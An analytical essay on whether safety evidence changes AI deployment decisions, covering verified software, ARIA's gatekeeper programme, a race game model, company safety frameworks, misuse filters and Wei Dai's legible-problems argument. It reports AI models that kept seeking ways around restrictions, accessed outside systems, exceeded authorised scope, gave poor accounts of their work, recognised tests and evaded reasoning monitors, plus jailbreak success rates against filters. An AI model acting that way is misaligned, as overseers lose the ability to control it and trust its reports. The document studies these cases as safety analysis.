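CompCert shows that software with a mathematical proof can still have bugs outside what the proof covers. It is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and its core has been proved to preserve the code's meaning. When independent researchers tested CompCert and many other compilers with random inputs, they found 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. Even after six years of computer time, the researchers found none of the translation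 errors in the verified core that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. seL4 was also slightly slower than an unverified alternative, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message compared with 206. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, which is a reasonable hope because the checker can verify a proof regardless of what wrote it.

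HACMS is good evidence that researchers can supply justified confidence (premise 2), but mostly in ordinary software. Whether seL4 works correctly depends on how a computer behaves and hardly at all on the weather or the gas supply. Software verified in this way could keep intruders out of a grid's computers. It could also confine an unverified AI to one compartment and block any of its commands that fall outside set limits, though the AI might still choose badly among the permitted commands.

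HACMS is much weaker evidence for premise 3, that proofs change decisions about deployment. The researchers studied uses in ground robots, military vehicles and satellites, but produced only reports and a few prototypes. Fisher and colleagues say that industry was adopting seL4, but they also expect full proofs to remain too expensive in some sectors unless regulators, courts or insurers demand them.

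### An acceptable substitute

Dalrymple recognised that a proof would achieve little if nobody used the system it described. In his words, safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". Under the deployment rule, the electricity company compares using a system with not using it, but in practice it may also be offered an unverified AI and have to include that in the comparison.

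Suppose the unverified controller would save the company £10 million a year, and the verified one £6 million because it keeps more power in reserve. If the unverified controller adds £20 million a year in expected blackout losses, society is better off with the verified one. But a company that bears only a tenth of those losses expects to gain £8 million a year from the unverified controller, and will choose it if the regulator allows it. The company will choose the verified controller only if it performs almost as well, or if someone makes the company pay for the blackouts or bans the unverified one.

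The programme therefore had to answer three doubts, and Dalrymple assigned each to a separate strand. The tooling strand would show that people can specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand would show that a verified controller can outperform unverified ones, at least in simulation. The applications strand would show that an organisation would use a verified controller.

### The race between two developers

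Dalrymple's larger hope was that rival developers or countries would agree to use their most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers until the period of greatest danger was over. An appendix to the thesis models this as a game in which two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI.

Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. Losing to a rival with mainstream AI is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to both. Dalrymple sets the probability of an accident at 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. If both players choose the same approach, each wins half the time. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.

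Safe design is worth less than mainstream AI because it holds back the most profitable uses for T years. During those years it earns a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, and afterwards it earns everything. Its overall value is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each year at the US interest rate of the time. If a successful programme made T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, then γᵀ is about 0.595 and α about 0.66. A player who loses a race between two safe designs still gets at least 99% of the winner's value.

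The expected payoffs follow from these numbers. A player who goes mainstream against a safe rival, for example, gets

0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.65 ≈ 0.51.

| Your payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If your rival chooses safe design, your payoff is 0.66 for doing the same and 0.51 for going mainstream. If your rival goes mainstream, you do better by going mainstream too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Both players do best by cooperating, and neither gains by cheating, but each has to trust the other. With these payoffs, safe design is the better choice only if you think there is at least a 57% chance that your rival will choose it.

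Dalrymple says this kind of cooperation is possible if safe systems earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value during a wait of less than 15 years. These thresholds are slightly too lenient. With his other numbers, cooperation is stable only if α is above about 0.51. If α₀ is 5%, the wait can last just over 14 years, and a 15-year wait requires an α₀ of nearly 9%.

The length of the wait also matters much more than the income. If safe systems earned nothing until the end, players could still cooperate through a wait of about 13 years, so earning 5% adds only one year. Dalrymple guessed that people currently expected a wait of 30 years and earnings of 3%. On those figures, both players have nothing to negotiate because they prefer a mainstream race to waiting together.

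The result depends even more on the assumed 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose this figure to represent minimal confidence either way, not as an estimate from evidence. If players put the risk below about 34%, each does better by going mainstream even when the other holds back. At 10%, a player whose rival holds back gets 0.89 by going mainstream and only 0.66 by holding back too. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players go mainstream even though both would prefer that neither did.

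In this model, the halt assumption holds only among players who are very frightened, expect a fairly short wait and trust each other. A gatekeeper could shorten the wait and increase earnings during it, but a proof that one grid controller is safe would do little to convince a rival that mainstream AI is dangerous.

### What became of the programme

University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the applications strand had nine research teams working towards AI with safety guarantees. ARIA had also set aside £18 million for the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple wanted that work done under tight security, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also help people with harmful specifications.

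ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main award closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities he had meant to fund, and that he would probably not have picked a winner. ARIA put the £18 million into tooling instead.

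ARIA then scaled back its plan to use gatekeepers on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped its planned second round of funding for such applications but let the existing projects finish. Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. She writes in her thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

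None of this shows that gatekeepers fail. ARIA has not reported that a proof of a grid controller failed, or that a grid operator refused to use a controller after seeing a proof. The turn to cybersecurity also makes sense for other reasons, since HACMS had already succeeded there and feedback comes faster in software than in power stations.

One of ARIA's reasons, however, does count against the halt assumption. The programme had meant to offer a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chatbot. ARIA now says that events have falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI" (AI useful for both good and harm) "might not be made openly available", as developers released it without waiting for a gatekeeper. But this is a funder's judgement about general access to AI, and grid operators may be willing to wait much longer.

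As of late November 2026, ARIA names no organisation that uses a gatekeeper in its real operations. A team working on medicine supply chains seems to have come closest. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and started working with industrial partners, but ARIA does not report a verified system in use.

Ammann still lists grid balancing among the uses she hopes for later. She points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that the parties involved are willing to act on it, and that a regulator needs good reason to believe the proof applies to the installed system. Nobody has yet tested this by taking such a proof to a grid operator that had refused an AI controller for lack of evidence.

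## Safeguards and release decisions at AI companies

Several times a year, the companies that build the most capable general models must decide whether they have good enough evidence that a new model is safe to release. No grid operator has yet had to make a similar decision about a safety proof. The companies' staff test the model and its safeguards, and their leaders then decide who may use it and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised in writing to hold back dangerous models until they have adequate safeguards. Both companies therefore once claimed that Premise 3, that decision-makers wait for good evidence and act on it, was true of them.

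The promises became harder to keep in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and held back a finished model. Anthropic weakened its promise in February but later delayed its next model anyway.

### How a framework ties release to safeguards

Both companies have a *safety framework*, a policy that sets a model's required safeguards according to how dangerous its abilities are. The company picks abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must put the matching safeguards in place before going further.

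Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2025 policy groups these measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which get stricter as models get more dangerous.

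OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels of capability in dangerous fields, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also has to control the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This is sensible because a company's own laboratory is also a deployment setting, and a model that can attack computers may do so during training.

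Neither company's commitment includes a numerical pass mark like those in the eye-screening trial. At OpenAI, senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group recommend which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The people who decide whether the evidence is good enough therefore work for the company that will profit from the release.

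A company could fully follow its safety framework for years without changing a single decision if its safeguards were always ready by the planned launch date. We learn much more when the safeguards are late or a test goes badly. A company that then delays or cancels the launch, or restricts who can use the model, is probably taking its safeguards seriously.

### Misuse filters and the release of Claude Opus 4

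*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's best-known safeguard against misuse, a pair of filters. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the filters should allow or block, and use it to generate many artificial examples. They use these examples to train one filter that reads what the user types and another that reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through. The output filter stops many common tricks, and the input filter stops attempts to fool the output filter. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

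The filters are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Someone trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works only once is much less useful to them.

People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the filters. None of them found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team built a more permissive version and tested it with computer-generated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. The new filters raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. The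 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested a different version from the one that was practical to use.

These figures could change a release decision. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to the user and the computing costs 0.2 units. The net benefit is 0.8 units without the filters and about 0.75 with them. Suppose also that one request in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon. Under the deployment rule, the unprotected model is worth releasing only if a successful attempt does less than about 93,000 units of harm. The filters raise that limit to about 1.7 million. If the harm is between the two limits, the model is worth releasing only with the filters.

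However, an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 4.4% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. Still, the success rate for one attempt greatly overstates how well the filters would work against a patient attacker.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), addresses a weakness in the original design. An answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it, so the new filter reads both together. Running this filter on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a lighter filter checks all the traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. Small probes also check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The combined system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to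 run the full filter on every exchange, and it refuses about one in 2,000 real requests. It also held up well over 1,700 hours of attacks. Such research reduces the alignment tax, which gives companies less reason to leave the filters out.

Anthropic has also improved the attacks it uses for testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. However, Anthropic judged the comparison itself. If such a system fails to get past a filter, that is better evidence that the filter works than the failure of a weaker attacker.

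Filters of this kind were part of the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but had not established that it would. As a precaution, it released the model under its ASL-3 standard, which it had never applied to a model before.

Under its own policy, Anthropic needed either the safeguards or better evidence that Opus 4 was harmless before it could release the model. The filters allowed it to launch without breaking that rule, and they may well have made a May release possible. But the research behind them dates from January, and they were ready when the company needed them, so we can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have kept a finished model off the market for months if the filters had failed.

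Companies can also vary the safeguards by user. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards and access for each. Because the underlying model is the same, a difference in capability can't explain why some people may use only one of them. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists a new pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

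### Letting agents work without asking

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can run programs, change files and send messages by itself, so developers often make agents ask for permission before they do anything sensitive. This works well for short tasks, but an agent that works for two days and asks every ten minutes will ask 288 times, including in the middle of the night. Its user will probably either stop reading the requests carefully or leave the agent waiting for hours.

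A deployment setting is defined partly by how autonomously the model works, so a safeguard that makes some of this approval unnecessary directly opens new settings. The same model can then work while its user is away.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had made available to some employees. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and reported back, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

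The old controls mostly judged one action at a time, which misses cases where a series of acceptable steps leads to an unacceptable result. On the electricity company's grid, for example, opening any one of ten circuits might be routine, while opening all ten within an hour could overload the remaining lines. Someone who approves each command separately might never notice the risk of an overload.

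OpenAI made four changes before restoring access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions late in a long session. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. With the monitor, users no longer have to catch every bad sequence of actions alone. OpenAI also made the sessions easier for users to inspect.

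OpenAI checked the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of restored access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The reruns were few and didn't reproduce the original sessions exactly. OpenAI also designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the reruns are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. The finding of "no serious circumvention" also doesn't rule out circumvention that nobody noticed.

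Even so, it is the best case so far of safeguards making it possible to deploy AI in a setting. OpenAI withdrew access because of a safety problem and restored it after working on the problem, for the same users doing the same sort of work. The safeguards therefore seem to have influenced the company's decision to restore access. We can't tell how much the monitor contributed, because the model had also had more training.

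The case gives less support to the other half of premise 3, that decision-makers wait. OpenAI let employees use the model before it had any of these safeguards, relying on tests that turned out to be inadequate. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies need limited, closely watched use to find what the tests missed. As with Waymo, this is reasonable only if each failure does limited damage, and keeping the model inside a company doesn't guarantee that. One of the model's unauthorised actions had effects outside OpenAI before anyone there could undo it.

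### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. OpenAI's worst incident, in July, involved the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was also about to finish a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, so it had to decide what to do with it just after the company's safeguards had publicly failed.

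| Date in 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and its safeguards as sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with limits on cybersecurity work |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
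| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came a day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI then required its strictest security safeguards for any work that involved Astra, before it knew whether the model was Critical. A cautious framework should work this way, since the alternative is to treat a model as harmless until someone proves otherwise.

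OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated Astra's cybersecurity capability as Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

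OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then reported two main improvements over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model went after a tempting target outside its task | 56% | 0% |

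On the first test, the share of requests that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Under the deployment rule, this is a net gain only if a successful misuse of Astra does less than about five times as much harm as a successful misuse of Sol. Astra is far better at attacking well-protected systems, so a successful misuse of it might do more harm than that. OpenAI supplements refusals by filtering requests, watching for suspicious accounts and restricting what those accounts can ask, so the rate of actual harm should be much lower than 8.5%.

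The second test gave the model a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around its assigned task, while OpenAI's usual safeguards monitored it without intervening. A result of zero is impressive compared with 56%, but by the rule of three, even 100 tests without an attack would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. Relying on the result also means assuming that Astra would behave the same way if the opportunity were real.

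OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Others who defend computer systems were to get access later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A monitor could also stop an ordinary user's task if it looked unauthorised, even when the work was legitimate and had nothing to do with security.

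The safeguards delayed this release and determined who could use which abilities, but it's harder to say that they caused it. OpenAI was already calling Astra an upcoming model on 7 August, and released it 27 days later. The company decided for itself that the risk was low enough, and because its framework has no numerical limit, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards met a standard set beforehand. However, OpenAI also interrupted its most valuable training runs, which it would have had little reason to do if the safeguards were only a formality.

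### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

A cancelled release is better evidence of how safeguards affect release decisions than one that goes ahead. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done.

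This case fits the halt assumption, since OpenAI recognised a safety problem and held the model back. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a poor account of what it did is a bad product, so releasing it would have driven customers away. The company also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so the delay cost it much less than having no new model would have. A harder test of the assumption would be a case where customers couldn't see the problem and the company had nothing else to offer.

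Around the same time, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after another security lapse, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access for the models.

OpenAI has since also called for evidence at earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal and accepts that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases.

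Safety research has also made safeguards harder to ignore. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that must give permission before a research model can produce any output. Work involving agents needs an approved safety justification. If someone orders a model to stop, its output ends within 35 seconds, and if the central system fails, the models that depend on it stop working too. Such monitoring takes more computing than a company would need just to appear safe. eWeek says it adds 20% to the computing used during development.

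OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor. If the delay was for safety, we would expect the new model to be safer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) and the release's system card (its official safety document) provide mixed evidence on whether it is.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
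| Successful attacks on recently disclosed browser flaws, in an internal test | 53.5%, up from 31.5% |
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Telling users about obstacles it met | Worse |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse at first, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Signs that it recognises when it is being tested | More |
| Usefulness for permitted cybersecurity work | Lower |

The third row is awkward for OpenAI, because poor reporting to users was one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the unreleased GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. But it released GPT-6.2 with the same kind of problem at least partly unsolved, which suggests that its standard for release depends on judgement and can't be very precise. The release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut,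 so OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait much longer.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the same document. He argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. The new model is also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter, though he accepts that for now a monitor can catch particular attempts at sabotage if it sees both the model's reasoning and its actions.

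This criticism applies to the evidence for the whole Astra series. The result of zero in the cheating test might reflect good training, or the model might only have recognised the test.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a model's permitted uses narrowing as its capabilities grow. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at finding and exploiting flaws, so OpenAI tightened the default limits, which it acknowledges hinders some legitimate research. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals only for a smaller group with separate approval. The new model is therefore less useful than the old one for most people who do security work.

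OpenAI might not have needed such strict limits if it had found better ways to tell defenders from attackers. Good safety research could allow deployment in more settings in this case, but OpenAI allowed fewer because of the evidence it had.

### Anthropic's weaker promise and its later delay

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, saying it wanted version 3.0 to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new version also weakened the commitment that matters most for the halt assumption. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

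Anthropic had promised to hold a model back whenever the expected harm was too high. It now also counts R, the term in the deployment rule for what is lost by waiting while others go ahead. A promise to wait is of little use to the argument if it lapses when R is large, because that is when people would want to rely on it. The earlier promise was never quite as firm as it sounded, because the company had always kept the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

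Anthropic has replaced the firm commitment with a published list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. GovAI thinks these are valuable for transparency, although they still rely mostly on the company's own account. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow in practice.

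That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it considerably weakens the case for premise 3. If the company would have broken its old commitment under pressure, that commitment was never good evidence that the company would wait.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), produced under the new arrangement, sets out the argument about misalignment in numbered claims, rather like a safety case. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model has it anyway, the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

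Such phrases are hard to put into a deployment rule. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards would work 60% of the time, the remaining risk is at most 0.4%. If the figures are 5% and 50%, which fit the wording equally well, it is at most 2.5%, about six times as high. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on how large a catastrophe Anthropic has in mind, and if L is large enough, neither is acceptable.

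The same report lists changes to two of the policy's thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can improve it, particularly in a field that changes this fast. But a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them from one model to the next, while the makers of IDx-DR could not change the criteria for their device once their trial had begun.

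On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that its weaker policy doesn't obviously require. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

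Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports for CNN that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur mentions only the delay to training. A pause in releases would affect the deployment set at once, whereas a pause in training affects models that nobody can use yet.

Amodei points out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic is giving up almost half of it by waiting six weeks. But the company had released two new models three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

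Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. During the wait, the company may still use the model for safety work once it is cleared for internal use. The restriction applies to internal research, which customers never see, whether or not anyone has found a fault in the model.

The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes wait for better safeguards without a scandal forcing it to, but weaker evidence that the safeguards will determine when the wait ends. Anthropic has named both a month, January, and a higher standard. If the standard hasn't been met by January, it will be easier to judge which of the two determines the timing.

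Neither company seems to consider such choices dependable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur reports that he considers voluntary commitments insufficient, since one careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful. He wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use and commercial release.

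OpenAI made its own proposals within hours. The Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve. It says its own pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were keeping to comparable standards.

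OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has meanwhile given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Amodei's version would go further and put AI companies in roughly the position of the company behind IDx-DR, which needed a regulator's approval before release.

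## Solving the problems that decision-makers can see

In 2026 AI companies delayed or restricted models that were too good at hacking, exceeded their instructions or gave poor accounts of their own work. Executives understand all these problems, and customers would have noticed some of them. Wei Dai believes AI also poses dangers that hardly any executive would delay a release over. If he is right, research that solves the familiar problems may do harm, because it lets companies release powerful AI while the other dangers remain.

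Dai made this argument in November 2025 in a short post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which people were still citing in forum discussions in May 2026. He thought of it while trying to work out why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often asked for more philosophers in the field. He realised he wanted philosophers to work on problems that are currently illegible, meaning company leaders and policymakers can't recognise or understand them.

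### Dai's argument in steps

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while an illegible problem is unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems before deployment.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He compares this work to making AI more capable, because both bring powerful AI closer.

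The value would be low even without the last step. If leaders do wait, someone has to solve the legible problem before they deploy, so one more researcher mainly changes the date of deployment, and often doesn't change even that. If a company is waiting for solutions to two problems and the slower one will take until year 5, solving the other in year 3 instead of year 4 doesn't make deployment any earlier.

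When asked for examples of legible problems, Dai suggested "wokeness" for xAI and, for most companies, an AI that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build bioweapons on request.

Dai's argument and the original claim that safety research widens the deployment set both depend on premise 3, that decision-makers wait for good evidence and act on it. Both sides assume that progress on safety leads to deployment, but they disagree about whether this does more good than harm.

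One commenter objected that even careful companies release software with known problems and fix them later. Dai replied that he could restate his argument in terms of problems "actually likely to gate deployment". This revision is fair, but it limits his criticism to the same research that supporters of the original claim want to promote.

His argument is also about very powerful general AI. Letting clinics use an AI eye exam takes no time away from people working on the philosophical problems he worries about, except perhaps indirectly, if the profits fund more powerful systems.

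### A dated example

Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as someone solves one legible problem, which will happen in year 5. Researchers will solve an illegible problem in year 8, so people will use the AI for three years with that problem unsolved. If extra safety work solves the legible problem in year 3, the company will release the AI two years sooner, and people will use it for five years with the illegible problem unsolved.

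As long as the illegible problem takes longer to solve,

years of use with it unsolved = (year of its solution) − (year of release).

Extra work reduces this number only if it brings the illegible problem's solution forward by more than it brings the release forward.

| What happens | Release | Illegible problem solved | Years of use with it unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 |
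| Extra work speeds up only the legible problem | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 |
| It also speeds up the illegible problem by two years | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 |
| It speeds up the illegible problem by four years | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 |
| Someone makes the illegible problem legible before year 5 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |

The last row shows why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it. It can even be better if other illegible problems remain. Suppose a second illegible problem won't be solved until year 12. If researchers solve the first one immediately, the company still releases the AI in year 5, seven years before the second is solved. If they make the first one legible instead, the company waits until year 8, which shortens the gap to four years.

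Once decision-makers can see the problem, though, solving it faster does harm by this measure. A solution in year 6 instead of year 8 raises the four years back to six. Dai points out this reversal and thinks organisations should change direction when it happens, which would be hard for a research team that has just begun to succeed.

The example treats every year of use as equally dangerous. An AI released in year 3 would probably be weaker than one released in year 5, and people might learn from its mistakes while the mistakes are still small. The example also ignores what people lose by waiting and any danger before release. Some commenters noted that a catastrophe could begin while a company is still training or testing a model, in which case delaying the release might not prevent it.

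### Two problems that few leaders recognise

Many readers asked Dai for examples of illegible problems. He was reluctant at first, because most people would not understand a real example or would dismiss it. Five days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list covering unsolved questions in philosophy, flaws in particular alignment proposals, dangers from how human nature interacts with AI, and strategic mistakes.

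Dai calls one of these problems "morality is scary". He thinks human morality often comes from status games that amplify random aspects of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. An AI that faithfully served its users' moral views could then help them do terrible things while passing any test of whether it does what they want. Dai has also suggested that so few people discuss this because admitting you hold a moral view to gain status lowers your status.

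Another problem is the manipulation of people by AI, whether or not anyone intends it. A company can easily recognise a chatbot that tricks people out of their savings, but it is much harder to judge one that talks people into new moral beliefs. To block bad arguments and let good ones through, the company would need to know what good reasoning about values is, and philosophers don't agree on that. Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. Judging by progress in comparable fields, he thinks this could take at least several decades.

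That estimate weakens Dai's case against work on legible problems. If the illegible problem is not solved until year 30, releasing the AI in year 3 instead of year 5 means that people use it for 27 years instead of 25 before the problem is solved, an increase of only 8%. Dai's own list includes the idea that short pauses in AI development may have surprisingly little value compared with long ones. If that is right, losing two years before release does little harm.

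Some readers doubted that illegible problems matter as much as Dai thinks. One commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that the longer a problem has been around without anyone explaining how it would cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is weak evidence about problems that few people have studied.

The same reader had suggested that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after developers build a very powerful AI, as long as the AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it. In that case, using the AI for years with a problem unsolved might do little lasting damage. Dai answered that morality is scary, because people would have to decide what to correct, and public pressure could lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones.

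### If leaders don't wait

Another common reply to Dai is that companies will release AI even if legible problems remain unsolved. One commenter expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even after being clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another argued that Carlsmith would be working on such problems at Anthropic. Without his help, this commenter said, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, but dangerously capable AI would arrive just as soon.

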